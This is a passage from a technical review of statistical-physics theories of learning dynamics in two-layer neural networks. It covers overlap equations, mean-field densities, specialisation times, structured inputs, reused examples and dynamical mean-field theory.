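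Veiga and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between the network's overlaps and the solution of the equations. This bound grows only with the logarithm of $K$. They found the earlier bounds by Goldt and colleagues too coarse for wide layers. For ReLU, however, their way of verifying the theorem's conditions requires the covariance matrix of the pre-activations to have no eigenvalues near zero. This is impossible when $K+M>N$, because the weight vectors are then linearly dependent.

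Veiga and colleagues tested how the final error scales with $N$ by simulating networks with $K=8$, $M=4$, error-function units and noisy labels. For $\eta\propto N^{-1/2}$ the error should fall as $N^{-0.5}$, and the fitted exponents were between $-0.46$ and $-0.50$. For $\eta\propto N^{-1/4}$ the fitted exponents were between $-0.20$ and $-0.30$. The width was fixed in these tests. With growing width there were too many equations to solve, so they show only simulations with $N=100$, which is too small to separate the cases clearly.

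The powers of $N$ in the table also leave out the extra time that random initial weights add to the plateau. They apply to initial overlaps that do not depend on $N$, so the simulations used specially constructed initial weights.

### A density of hidden units

The infinite-width theory, the other theory called "mean-field", replaces the individual hidden units with a density $f_t(w)$ of weight vectors. With outputs divided by $K$, the equation of Mei and colleagues for this density is

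$$\partial_t f_t=\nabla\cdot\big(f_t\,\nabla U\big),\qquad U(w)=-\langle\phi^*(x)\,g(\lambda_w)\rangle+\int\langle g(\lambda_w)\,g(\lambda_{w'})\rangle\,f_t(w')\,dw',$$

where $\lambda_w$ is the pre-activation of a unit with weight vector $w$, and $t$ is measured in suitable units. Each unit moves downhill in the potential $U$. The first term draws it towards weight vectors whose output correlates with the labels, and the second pushes it away from functions that other units already supply. For a teacher–student task with Gaussian inputs, both terms consist of the familiar averages $I_2$.

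The loss is a convex function of the density, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Mei and colleagues explain why this does not guarantee that gradient descent on a wide network succeeds. Units move continuously, so the density cannot disappear in one region and reappear in another, even if that would lower the loss. For example, if the units form two separate groups, the share of units in each group cannot change while the groups remain apart.

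Proofs of convergence therefore need further conditions. Arnaboldi and colleagues credit Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; Chizat and Bach; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos with the density equation and with showing that it converges to perfect learning under certain conditions on the architecture and the initial weights. Mei and colleagues also study training with weight decay and with random noise added to every update. The noise adds a diffusion term to the equation, which spreads the units out. The density then converges to the minimum of a modified loss that penalises concentrated distributions, and the number of steps required does not depend on the number of hidden units.

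Symmetry can make the equation easy enough to solve numerically. In one test, Mei and colleagues trained a network with 40 inputs and 800 hidden units to distinguish two classes of Gaussian inputs with the same mean but different variances. Rotating the inputs does not change this task, so a density of weight vectors that starts out the same in all directions stays that way, and one only needs to solve for the distribution of the vectors' lengths. The measured histograms of lengths closely matched the numerical solution. A finite set of weight vectors does not have this rotational symmetry, so the simplification appears only in the limit of infinitely many hidden units.

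### From overlaps to the density

Arnaboldi and colleagues connect the two theories through a single condition. The equations for the overlaps hold whenever $\eta/(KN)$ is small, with an error proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/(KN)}$ that may grow exponentially with time. A large input dimension, a low learning rate or a wide hidden layer can each satisfy this condition. A student with five inputs can therefore follow deterministic equations if it has enough hidden units.

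To handle wide students, Arnaboldi and colleagues first reduce the number of these equations. They split each student vector into a part in the space spanned by the teacher vectors and a remainder perpendicular to it. All perpendicular directions are equivalent in the task, so if they are also equivalent in the initial distribution, only the length of the remainder matters. Each unit then needs $M+1$ numbers: its overlaps $R_{i1},\dots,R_{iM}$ and the squared length $q_i$ of its remainder. With $N=784$, $K=1{,}000$ and $M=4$, this reduces 504,500 overlaps to 5,000 numbers.

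The overlaps between student units, which the equations still contain, are approximated by

$$Q_{ik}\approx(RT^{-1}R^\top)_{ik}+\sqrt{q_iq_k}\;\xi_{ik}\qquad(i\neq k),$$

where $\xi_{ik}$ is the cosine of the angle between two random perpendicular directions. One averages the equations over $\xi_{ik}$. For high-dimensional inputs, the cosines are of order $1/\sqrt N$ and can be set to zero. The error that this reduction causes in the loss is of order $1/\sqrt K$, up to a logarithm, with an additional $1/\sqrt N$ if the cosines are dropped.

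Quadratic units show the effect of a short input. Averaging over the cosines adds the term

$$-\frac{8q_i}{K}\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}q_j}{N-M}$$

to the rate of change of $q_i$. It shrinks the perpendicular parts because units crowded into a few directions interfere with one another. For $N=5$ and $M=2$ the denominator $N-M$ is 3, and the term matters. For $N=1{,}000$ and $M=5$ it is 995, and the term is negligible. The paper's simulations at both sizes agree with the equations, apart from finite-size effects.

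The same reduction turns the density over $N$-dimensional weight vectors into a density over $M+1$ variables, without changing the loss. The equations for the $K$ units then describe $K$ particles drawn from this density, which connects the overlap method to the infinite-width theory. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) uses a density over only two variables, a unit's output weight and its overlap $s$ with a single teacher direction. Two units with overlaps $s$ and $s_1$ interact as if their overlap with each other were $ss_1$, which is the approximation above with the cosine set to zero.

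The full overlap equations track every hidden unit and include the noise of the single-example gradient, but there are too many of them when $K$ is large. The reduced equations still track each unit's relation to the teacher, but omit the individual student–student overlaps and the squared term, which is negligible for small $\eta/K$. A density does not track individual units or distinguish 1,000 hidden units from 10,000, but it still gives the fraction of units that align with each teacher unit.

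Both simplifications require a teacher with few hidden units. For $K=M=100$, the reduced equations still involve 10,100 numbers. If the teacher's number of hidden units grows with the input dimension, so does the number of variables in the density.

### Moments of the overlaps

Zhou and colleagues study the case where teacher and student have the same number of hidden units and $K/N$ stays fixed as both $K$ and $N$ grow. The teacher's weights are random, the labels have no noise, and they train only the student's first layer. Both networks' outputs include a factor $1/\sqrt K$. After every step, they rescale the student's whole weight matrix to a fixed total length, which keeps each $Q_{ii}$ close to 1 in simulations. Their learning rate $\eta$ corresponds to $2\eta/K$ in a soft committee machine with unit output weights.

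Instead of single overlaps, they follow the moments of the overlap distribution:

$$\bar R_p=\frac1K\sum_{i,n}R_{in}^p,\qquad \bar Q_p=\frac1K\sum_{i,k}Q_{ik}^p,\qquad \bar T_p=\frac1K\sum_{n,m}T_{nm}^p .$$

These are enough to calculate the loss. Inserting the Hermite series for $I_2$, with coefficients $\mu_\ell$, gives

$$\epsilon_g=\frac12\sum_{\ell\ge1}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\big(\bar T_\ell-2\bar R_\ell+\bar Q_\ell\big),$$

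so every order of the expansion contributes its own part. Zhou and colleagues define the loss without the factor $\tfrac12$, so their values are twice those given here.

The student learns the linear part first. One example changes the first moments by

$$\Delta\bar R_1=\frac{2\eta\mu_1^2}{N}(\bar T_1-\bar R_1),\qquad \Delta\bar Q_1=\frac{4\eta\mu_1^2}{N}(\bar R_1-\bar Q_1).$$

Together these make $\bar T_1-2\bar R_1+\bar Q_1$ decay as $e^{-4\eta\mu_1^2\alpha}$. This combination is $1/(KN)$ times the squared distance between the sum of the student vectors and the sum of the teacher vectors. The student needs on the order of $N/\eta$ examples to match its sum to the teacher's.

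The quadratic part takes on the order of $N^2/\eta$ examples. Its equations are

$$\Delta\bar R_2=\frac{4\eta\mu_2^2}{N^2}\Big[\bar T_2-\bar Q_2+\frac NK\bar R_2(\bar Q_2-\bar R_2)\Big],$$

$$\Delta\bar Q_2=\frac{8\eta\mu_2^2}{N^2}\Big[2(\bar R_2-\bar Q_2)+\frac NK(\bar R_2+\bar T_2-2\bar Q_2)+\frac NK\bar Q_2(\bar Q_2-\bar R_2)\Big].$$

A random student starts with $\bar R_2=K/N$ and $\bar Q_2=\bar T_2=1+K/N$, so $\bar Q_2$ already has its final value. These values imply that $\bar R_2$ grows at once while $\bar Q_2$ falls. $\bar Q_2$ later returns to its initial value as the student approaches the teacher's quadratic part.

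Equations for four changing numbers thus replace the $K^2+KM$ equations for the overlaps. The first pair follows from counting powers of $N$. The second pair needs the assumption, called Gaussian closure, that any small group of overlaps behaves like a set of jointly Gaussian variables. Gaussian closure concerns how the overlaps vary across pairs of hidden units, whereas the Gaussian pre-activations of the classical theory get their randomness from the inputs. The assumption is correct for random initial weights, and histograms from simulations support it early in training, but no one has proved that it continues to hold.

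The loss at the end of each stage follows from the Hermite coefficients:

| Stage | Examples | ReLU | Error function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.341 | 0.333 |
| Linear part learned | $N/\eta$ | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| Quadratic part learned | $N^2/\eta$ | 0.011 | no quadratic part |

The plateau for the error function is twice as high as in Saad and Solla's solution, where the loss per hidden unit approaches 0.0075 for large $K$. In their solution the student vectors can shrink, which makes the units almost linear. Here the vectors have fixed length, so the student produces cubic and higher terms, which add as much error as the teacher's terms that the student is missing.

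In simulations with $K=400$ and $N=100$, the four equations accurately predict the loss down to the last plateau for ReLU, tanh and ELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. For an activation with only linear and quadratic terms, they predict it down to zero. A second test, on ReLU networks with 100 inputs and several widths, also found close agreement. In this test, the equations started from each network's own moments, which removes the differences between random starts.

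### How long specialisation takes

After the quadratic stage, the student satisfies $\sum_iw_i=\sum_nw^*_n$ and $W^\top W=W^{*\top}W^*$, where the rows of $W$ and $W^*$ are the weight vectors. The second equation fixes the student only up to a rotation among its hidden units. Individual student–teacher overlaps are therefore still of order $1/\sqrt K$, and higher Hermite terms must drive specialisation. The relevant order $r$ is the lowest order above two whose Hermite coefficient is nonzero.

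For the error function, $r=3$ because its series for $I_2$ contains the cubic term $c^3/(24\pi)$. ReLU has no cubic term, so its $r$ is larger. Its second derivative is a delta function, and integrating by parts twice gives $\mu_4=\mathrm{He}_2(0)/\sqrt{2\pi}=-1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. This is nonzero, so $r=4$.

Let $\omega$ be the largest overlap of a student unit with any teacher unit, and let $t$ count examples. Without gradient noise, Zhou and colleagues estimate

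$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}\approx\frac{2r\eta}{KN}\,\frac{\mu_r^2}{r!}\,\omega^{r-1}.$$

Unlike the exponential growth in narrow networks, this growth has a rate that depends on $\omega$ and is tiny at first, so nearly all the time passes while $\omega$ is small. The starting value is the largest of $K$ Gaussian overlaps, or about $\sqrt{2\bar R_2\ln K/K}$. Integrating from there gives

$$t\sim\frac{K^{1+r/2}}{\eta\,(\log K)^{(r-2)/2}} .$$

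Gradient noise limits the learning rate. Each noisy step lengthens the student's weight matrix, and rescaling it shrinks $\omega$ by an amount proportional to $\eta^2\omega$. For the overlap to grow at all, $\eta$ must be below a limit of order $(\log K/K)^{(r-2)/2}$. At a fixed fraction of this limit, the specialisation time is of order

$$\frac{K^r}{(\log K)^{r-2}},$$

which is $K^3/\log K$ for the error function and $K^4/(\log K)^2$ for ReLU. A single student unit learning a single teacher unit with the same $r$ needs about $N^{r-1}$ examples, up to logarithms. The wide network needs one more power because each student unit must pick out one teacher unit from $K$, using only their combined output.

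The estimate relies on the unproved assumption that the other units do not, on average, cancel the growth of $\omega$. Simulations of the time from plateau to specialisation support it. Zhou and colleagues also measured specialisation times at $\eta=0.1$ for polynomial activations with $r$ from 3 to 6 and networks up to $K=N=560$. The times followed the first formula, which assumes a fixed learning rate. These measurements do not test the $K^r$ law, which requires lowering the learning rate as the network grows.

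The fixed learning rate worked surprisingly well. For the activation with $r=4$, balancing growth against noise gives a limit of roughly 0.04 at $K=N=560$, less than half the rate used. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call quadratic shielding. Most of the noise in a step disturbs the linear and quadratic parts that the student has already learned, and later training quickly corrects this. Only noise that rotates the hidden units among themselves accumulates, and its variance is proportional to $(\mu_r^2/r!)^2$ instead of $\mu_r^2/r!$. For ReLU, this raises the limit on the learning rate by a factor of about 75 but leaves the powers of $K$ unchanged.

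To test the explanation, they trained 16 copies of a student from the same initial weights, each on different examples, with $K=N=100$. The quadratic stage takes about 25,000 examples in this setup. If the repair works, the copies should drift apart more slowly over times longer than this stage. The drift slowed as predicted, and its dependence on $\mu_r$ changed from the second to the fourth power.

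Gaussian closure fails once specialisation begins, because about $K$ of the $K^2$ student–teacher overlaps become large and dominate the higher moments. Zhou and colleagues found no small closed system for this stage. They could close the equations only for students initialised with some information about the teacher. In one such run, with ELU units, $K=200$ and $N=50$, five variables were enough: the four moments and the common overlap of the matched pairs. Those equations skip the transition, because the initialisation already determines which teacher unit each student unit will match.

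The sign of the final overlaps depends on the activation. Beyond the linear term, ReLU has only even Hermite terms, so a student unit is as likely to turn away from its teacher unit as towards it. Zhou and colleagues saw both signs in simulations, and many students got stuck at a nonzero loss, as they did in the smaller networks of Huang and colleagues. At leading order, every combination of signs is a stationary state, though not necessarily a stable one. Units with tanh or ELU activations end up pointing towards their teacher units, although some tanh units temporarily point in opposite directions and cancel each other.

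### Very wide students at equilibrium

Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, reduce the overlaps in a similar way for ReLU networks, including students with $K\ge N$. Their calculation belongs to the equilibrium theory of learning from a fixed training set and, despite the title, does not follow training over time. Their $\alpha$ is $\beta P/(KN)$, the scaled dataset size written $a$ in the discussion of phase transitions.

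They keep three sums over the overlaps, which for $K=M$ are exactly $\bar Q_1$, $\bar R_1$ and $\bar R_2$. With $N=10^{12}$ inputs and a teacher of $10^6$ units, they find the continuous transition at $a\approx2\pi$ for every student width, from half the teacher's width up to $K\ge N$. Extra student units only lower the plateau before the transition. Setting $\bar Q_1=\bar R_1=1$ in their formula gives a plateau height of 0.091 for $K=M$. The height is half that for a much wider student, because its many units average out their own nonlinear terms.

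They report that the transition disappears when the teacher's width is comparable to $N$. At $K=M=N$ the error stays at $\tfrac14-\tfrac{3}{4\pi}$, or about 0.011, whatever the size of the dataset. This equals the error at the last ReLU plateau of Zhou and colleagues, where the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher but none of its individual units.

That result is doubtful because the calculation leaves out $\bar Q_2$. Afanah and Rosenow argue that the squares of the overlaps between random student vectors are negligible because the vectors are nearly perpendicular. Each square is small, but there are $K^2$ of them, and for random vectors they add $M/(8\pi N)$ to the error. This addition is negligible for a narrow teacher at any student width, so the result at $2\pi$ still holds. At $M=N$ it is 0.040, three and a half times the predicted error. Zhou and colleagues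 also cite an equilibrium theory by Barbier and colleagues in which networks of proportional width specialise once the dataset is large enough.

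## Correlated inputs, shared weights and reused examples

Training on photographs usually violates both assumptions behind the closed equations. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, and training passes many times over a limited number of images. Correlations between inputs increase the number of overlaps but don't change the form of the equations. Reusing examples makes the rates of change depend on the student's past.

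### One set of overlaps for each input variance

If the inputs are still Gaussian but have a covariance matrix $\Omega$, the pre-activations remain Gaussian, and the covariance of $\lambda_i$ and $\rho_n$ is $w_i\cdot\Omega w^*_n/N$. A training step adds a multiple of $x$ to $w_i$, so this covariance changes in proportion to $w^*_n\cdot\Omega x$, which is not a pre-activation. Treating it as a new variable introduces overlaps that contain $\Omega^2$, whose equations contain $\Omega^3$, and so on. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, credit Yoshida and Okada with finding this infinite hierarchy and closing it by using separate overlaps for each eigenvalue of $\Omega$.

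An eigenvalue $\nu$ is the variance of the inputs along the corresponding eigenvectors. Let $R^\nu_{in}$ be the part of $w_i\cdot w^*_n/N$ that comes from the directions with variance $\nu$, and define $T^\nu_{nm}$ in the same way. Integration by parts then gives

$$\frac{dR^\nu_{in}}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\nu\,v_i\Big[\langle e\,g''(\lambda_i)\rangle R^\nu_{in}+\sum_m v^*_mJ_2(i,m)\,T^\nu_{nm}-\sum_j v_jJ_2(i,j)\,R^\nu_{jn}\Big].$$

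The averages depend only on the total covariances, such as $\sum_\nu\nu R^\nu_{in}$, so the equations close again. The factor $\nu$ in front makes the student learn high-variance directions first. Suppose a linear unit starts at zero, and half of the directions have variance 1.9 and the other half 0.1. At a small learning rate, 95% of the initial loss decays as $e^{-3.8\eta\alpha}$ and the remaining 5% as $e^{-0.2\eta\alpha}$, so the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly.

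If all 784 eigenvalues differ, a student with $K=M=2$ has 5,488 changing overlaps, more than its 1,568 weights. The method saves work only if one groups similar eigenvalues or treats the overlaps as a smooth function of $\nu$.

### The hidden manifold model

Images are not Gaussian, and they fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Estimates of their effective dimension are about 14 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have 784 pixels, and about 35 for the CIFAR10 photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values. The hidden manifold model of Goldt, Mézard and colleagues imitates this. It draws $D$ standard normal latent variables $z_r$, mixes them with a fixed matrix $F$, and applies a nonlinear function $f$ to each result:

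$$x_i=f(u_i),\qquad u_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{r=1}^{D}F_{ir}z_r .$$

The teacher computes the label from the latent variables, but the student receives only $x$.

To see why the student's pre-activations are still Gaussian, take an $f$ with mean zero and split it into a linear part $bu$, with $b=\langle uf(u)\rangle$, and a remainder. The linear parts add up to a weighted sum of the latent variables, which is exactly Gaussian. The remainders are almost uncorrelated, because $u_i$ and $u_j$ have a correlation of order $1/\sqrt D$ and the covariance of their remainders is at most of order $1/D$. A sum of many such terms approaches a Gaussian. For the purpose of computing pre-activations, one can therefore replace each input by

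$$x_i\;\to\;b\,u_i+s\,\zeta_i,\qquad s^2=\langle f(u)^2\rangle-b^2,$$

with independent standard normal $\zeta_i$. This is the Gaussian equivalence property. (The paper prints the coefficient of the noise as $s^2$, which would give the inputs the wrong variance.) If $f$ is the sign function, $b^2=2/\pi$, so 64% of each input's variance carries information about the latent variables in linear form and 36% acts as noise, although the model adds none.

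The property requires $D$ to grow in proportion to $N$, and the student's weights must not align too closely with the columns of $F$ or products of them. The property fails when there is only one latent variable. With the sign function and $F_{i1}=\pm1$, every input component is $\pm\mathrm{sgn}(z_1)$, so a pre-activation takes only two values.

The equivalent inputs have covariance $b^2FF^\top/D+s^2I$. For the sign function, a random $F$ and $D/N=0.01$, the latent variables give 1% of directions variances between 52 and 77, while the other 99% have a variance of 0.36. The equations must therefore track two kinds of student–student overlap, one between the weight vectors themselves and one between their projections onto the latent space. The projected overlaps and the student–teacher overlaps become functions of the eigenvalues of $F^\top F/N$. When $D/N$ is small, these eigenvalues are all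 close to 1, and Goldt, Mézard and colleagues found that they could treat the functions as constants up to $D/N\approx0.2$. This turns the equations back into ordinary differential equations for a few numbers.

The full equations closely matched a single training run with $N=10{,}000$, $D=100$ and $K=M=2$ that started from the same overlaps. The agreement held for the loss, the overlaps and the output weights, and the student went through the usual plateau and specialisation. The equations also matched a run with about 1,000 inputs, the same number of latent variables and a deterministic $F$.

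Unlike with Gaussian inputs, the final error stays above zero even with clean labels and enough hidden units. The best linear estimate of a teacher pre-activation from the equivalent inputs leaves about $(s^2/b^2)\,D/N$ of its variance unexplained, or 0.6% in the example with the sign function. This explains why the error rises with $D/N$ and why Goldt, Mézard and colleagues found that it depends only weakly on the learning rate, since gradient flow would not recover the missing information either.

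### Tests on real images

Goldt and colleagues replaced the Gaussian inputs of a teacher–student task with MNIST images and kept the teacher's labels, with $M=4$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.1$. For students of several sizes, the final error agreed well with the error on a Gaussian data set of the same size.

This is a weak test of the Gaussian assumption. Near a perfect student, label noise disturbs the weights equally in all directions that affect the output, whatever the input distribution. The earlier formula for the final error then becomes

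$$\epsilon_g^*\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}\,\big\langle|\nabla\phi|^2\big\rangle,\qquad |\nabla\phi|^2=\sum_i v_i^2\,g'(\lambda_i)^2\,\frac{|x|^2}{N},$$

where $\nabla\phi$ is the gradient of the student's output with respect to its first-layer weights. Correlations between pixels do not appear in it, so inputs of the same average squared length should give nearly the same final error. The learning curve would be a stricter test, because it depends on the variance in each direction.

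On real image labels, the comparison can only be qualitative. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues trained students of different sizes to tell odd digits from even ones. All of them first reached about the same error as a student with one hidden unit, and the larger students improved on it only later. The same pattern appears in the hidden manifold model and on CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST images.

Uncorrelated Gaussian inputs clearly fail in another of their experiments. They trained 100 networks for one pass over the data and counted how often each training example ended up correctly classified. Nearly all the networks classified some CIFAR10 images correctly, and nearly all misclassified certain others. The hidden manifold model also has such easy and hard examples, but a teacher acting on uncorrelated Gaussian inputs produces none. Equations that contain only covariances cannot describe some effects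 of the inputs, even when the covariances are correct. For example, Mori and Weber cite a 2022 result by Ingrosso and Goldt that fully connected networks can develop localised filters because their inputs are non-Gaussian.

### Convolutional students

A convolutional network applies one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position of the input. A locally connected network applies a separate kernel at each position. Mori and Weber compare the two on inputs with $P$ positions and $D$ features per position, where $D$ goes to infinity and $P$ stays fixed. The teacher is convolutional and sums its outputs over all positions. Its kernel covers $k_t$ neighbouring positions, and the student's covers $k_s\ge k_t$.

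Each kernel consists of one weight vector per position it covers. With $w_l$ for the student's vectors and $w^*_m$ for the teacher's, the convolutional student has the overlaps

$$Q_{ll'}=\frac{w_l\cdot w_{l'}}{k_sD},\qquad R_{lm}=\frac{w_l\cdot w^*_m}{\sqrt{k_sk_t}\,D}.$$

The overlaps of the locally connected student also have position indices, and are written $Q^{(p,q)}_{ll'}$ and $R^{(p)}_{lm}$. For $P=4$, $k_s=3$ and $k_t=2$, the convolutional student has 12 distinct overlaps and the locally connected student has 102.

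If the positions are uncorrelated, both students follow the same learning curve, but the convolutional one is exactly $P$ times faster at any learning rate. Every position updates its kernel, so the linear terms are $P$ times as large. The squared term grows by the same factor because updates from different positions are perpendicular when $D$ is large. Single training runs at $D=1000$, with $P=4$ and $\eta=1$, matched the equations for both students.

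Correlation between positions can reverse the result. At a correlation of $c=0.5$ and the same learning rate, the locally connected student learned faster. With noisy labels, it also ends with a lower error. In the formula for label noise, the gradient for a shared kernel is a sum over positions, and its squared length contains $P(P-1)$ cross terms proportional to $c$. The formula reproduces Mori and Weber's result for small learning rates. For $P=6$, $c=0.5$ and a teacher with $T=1$, the convolutional student's final error is 3.2 times that of the locally connected one. A lower learning rate can compensate for this. When Mori and Weber chose the best constant learning rate for each student and each length of training, the locally connected student did better in short runs and the convolutional student did better in long ones.

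The number of examples a convolutional student needs also depends on its kernel size. If its kernel is the same size as the teacher's ($k_s=k_t$), the number is proportional to $D$. If its kernel is larger, the teacher's kernel fits inside it in several positions, and the student reaches a plateau where opposite positions are equally good. The student escapes this plateau as it does in ordinary specialisation, so it needed on the order of $D\log D$ examples in numerical solutions.

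### Optimised training schedules

The equations also make it possible to calculate how settings should change during training. By the earlier equation for a linear unit with noisy labels, the loss at each moment falls fastest for

$$\eta=\frac{2\epsilon_g}{2\epsilon_g+\sigma^2}.$$

Late in training this becomes $\eta\approx1/\alpha$, and the loss falls as $\sigma^2/(2\alpha)$ instead of stopping at the floor that a constant learning rate leaves.

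Choosing the best setting at each step does not always minimise the error at the end of training, so Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, optimise the whole schedule at once. They treat settings such as the learning rate, dropout rate or example difficulty as controls in the equations for the overlaps, and use optimal control theory to minimise this final error.

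One of their schedules is for a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct clean inputs from noisy ones. For clean inputs from two Gaussian clusters, the optimal schedule typically lowers the noise at first and raises it moderately towards the end. The resulting reduction in error is 10% to 30% larger than the reduction from training at the constant noise level of the final test. This does not mean that the final error is 10% to 30% lower. On the MNIST digits 0 and 1, with 784 training images seen once each, the gain was up to 40%, and the optimal noise level first rose and then fell.

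Mignacco and Mori also optimised the order of easy and hard examples in a classification task. With a constant learning rate and little or no weight decay, the best order was easy, hard, easy. When they also optimised the learning rate, the best strategy was to show all the easy examples first and cut the learning rate sharply at the switch to hard ones.

### What changes when examples return

A training step affects the example it uses far more than any other. For a linear unit with clean labels and $\eta=0.1$, one step reduces the squared error on the current example by 19%, but at $N=784$ it reduces the average over new inputs by only 0.024%. When the example is reused, the student's output for it still contains part of the earlier correction, so the training loss falls below the generalisation error. The overlaps $Q$ and $R$ no longer give the covariances of the pre-activations on the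 training set, so they do not determine the training loss or the average update.

Goldt and colleagues studied this case by simulation, with 784 inputs, four teacher units and fixed output weights. With $50N$ training examples, nonlinear students generalised best when they had as many units as the teacher, as in online learning. With $4N$ examples, which is the number of first-layer weights in a four-unit student, larger students did better. Linear students always generalised best with one unit.

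In *Online learning from finite training sets in nonlinear networks* (1997), Sollich and Barber made an early attempt to extend the equations to examples drawn repeatedly from a fixed set of $\gamma N$ Gaussian inputs. A finite sample has different variances in different directions, even if the true distribution has the same variance in every direction. For $\gamma=2$, the sample variances range from 0.09 to 2.9. They therefore resolved the overlaps by the eigenvalues of the sample's correlation matrix, as one does for correlated inputs, and found that ten groups of eigenvalues were enough. They also added overlaps between the student vectors and combinations of the training inputs and their label noise.

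For linear networks, these overlaps close the equations exactly. For error-function units, Sollich and Barber averaged the update over all weight vectors with the current overlaps and assumed that the pre-activations on the training set are Gaussian. In simulations with one hidden unit, 100 inputs and little noise, the theory was accurate down to $\gamma=3$ but underestimated the error below that. With more noise and few examples, it still reproduced the rise in generalisation error due to overfitting, which the equations for fresh examples do not predict.

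With two hidden units, the theory predicted early training well but failed later. It always predicted specialisation, whereas the simulated students stayed on the plateau much longer or never left it, even with $\gamma=4$ and clean labels. A histogram at $\gamma=0.5$ showed that the pre-activations on the training set were not Gaussian. The random differences between runs shrank with $N$ as expected, so they do not explain the failure.

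### Equations with memory

Dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists first developed for disordered magnets, drops the Gaussian assumption and explicitly tracks each example's history instead. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes it as reducing the whole network to a random process for one representative neuron, with a memory term and noise correlated in time. The central quantities are a correlation function $C(t,s)$, which gives the overlap between the weights at times $t$ and $s$, and a response function $G(t,s)$, which measures how a small push at time $s$ changes the weights at time $t$.

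*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) states the equations for gradient descent in discrete steps. The student's pre-activation on a typical training example is

$$\lambda(t)=\xi(t)-\frac1\gamma\sum_{s<t}G(t,s)\,\ell'(s),$$

where $\ell'(s)$ is the derivative of that example's loss with respect to the pre-activation at step $s$. The first term, $\xi(t)$, is Gaussian with covariance $C$, and is what a new input would produce. The sum adds up the effects of all earlier updates on this example. Because $\ell'$ is a nonlinear function of the pre-activation, $\lambda(t)$ is generally not Gaussian, which is the effect that Sollich and Barber's approximation misses. With many examples per input dimension, the sum becomes negligible.

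The functions $C$ and $G$ are themselves averages over such processes, so one has to solve for the functions and the processes together. For 1,000 time steps, each two-time function has up to a million values, and computing each value involves a sum over earlier time steps. The number of equations still does not depend on $N$.

These equations are for gradient descent on the full training set. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proves a corresponding limit for stochastic gradient descent with batches much smaller than the training set. Over a few passes, each example comes up a random number of times, and this randomness does not average out as $N$ grows. In the limit, each example's pre-activation jumps at random times that follow a Poisson process. Taking $\gamma$ to infinity recovers the classical equations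 for the overlaps, and a small learning rate gives gradient flow on the training loss. The paper's numerical solutions show that, at larger learning rates, stochastic gradient descent can end in different local minima from gradient flow, with different generalisation errors.

Reusing examples can also make a task easier. For instance, the labels $y=\rho^3-3\rho$ have no linear correlation with the teacher's pre-activation $\rho$, and a single student unit trained on each example once needs about $N^2$ examples. After one step on an example, the student's pre-activation for that example contains $y$, so a second step on it can include terms in powers such as $y^3$. Because $y^3$ does correlate with $\rho$, such terms point towards the teacher. Fan and Wang confirm earlier findings that whether a number of examples proportional to $N$ is enough depends on such transformed labels.

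### When overfitting begins

In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) use equations with memory to find when a wide student starts to overfit. The student's output is an average over $K$ hidden units, both layers learn by gradient flow on the training loss, and the noisy labels depend on a single direction in the input space. To simplify the equations, they replace the student's error on each example, viewed as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. If all output weights start equal, six functions describe the network: the output weight, the overlap with the teacher direction, a correlation and a response function for a unit with itself, and a correlation and a response function for two different units.

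They let $K$ grow at a fixed number of examples per weight, 0.3 in their main example. If the output weights start at order 1, training has three stages:

| Time | Training error | Test error | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| order 1 | falls | falls equally | order 1 |
| between 1 and $K$ | falls slowly | roughly constant | growing, but well below $\sqrt K$ |
| order $K$ and later | falls to zero | rises | order $\sqrt K$ |

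In the first stage, the student learns the teacher direction. It cannot yet fit the label noise, because that requires output weights of order $\sqrt K$, which take a time of order $K$ to grow. At a fixed number of examples per weight, larger networks therefore overfit later. Once the output weights are large enough, the student also loses what it had learned, and its overlap with the teacher direction drops to order $1/\sqrt K$. A student whose output weights start at order $\sqrt K$ largely skips the first stage and learns little more than the best linear approximation to the labels.

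Although the theory uses a Gaussian approximation and gradient flow, its predicted training and test errors closely matched those of two-layer networks with 200 inputs trained by stochastic gradient descent. Montanari and Urbani also prove, without the approximation, that for bounded activation functions the gap between test and training error stays small for times much shorter than $K^{1/4}$. This confirms that wider networks overfit later, although the proven delay is much shorter than the predicted delay of order $K$.
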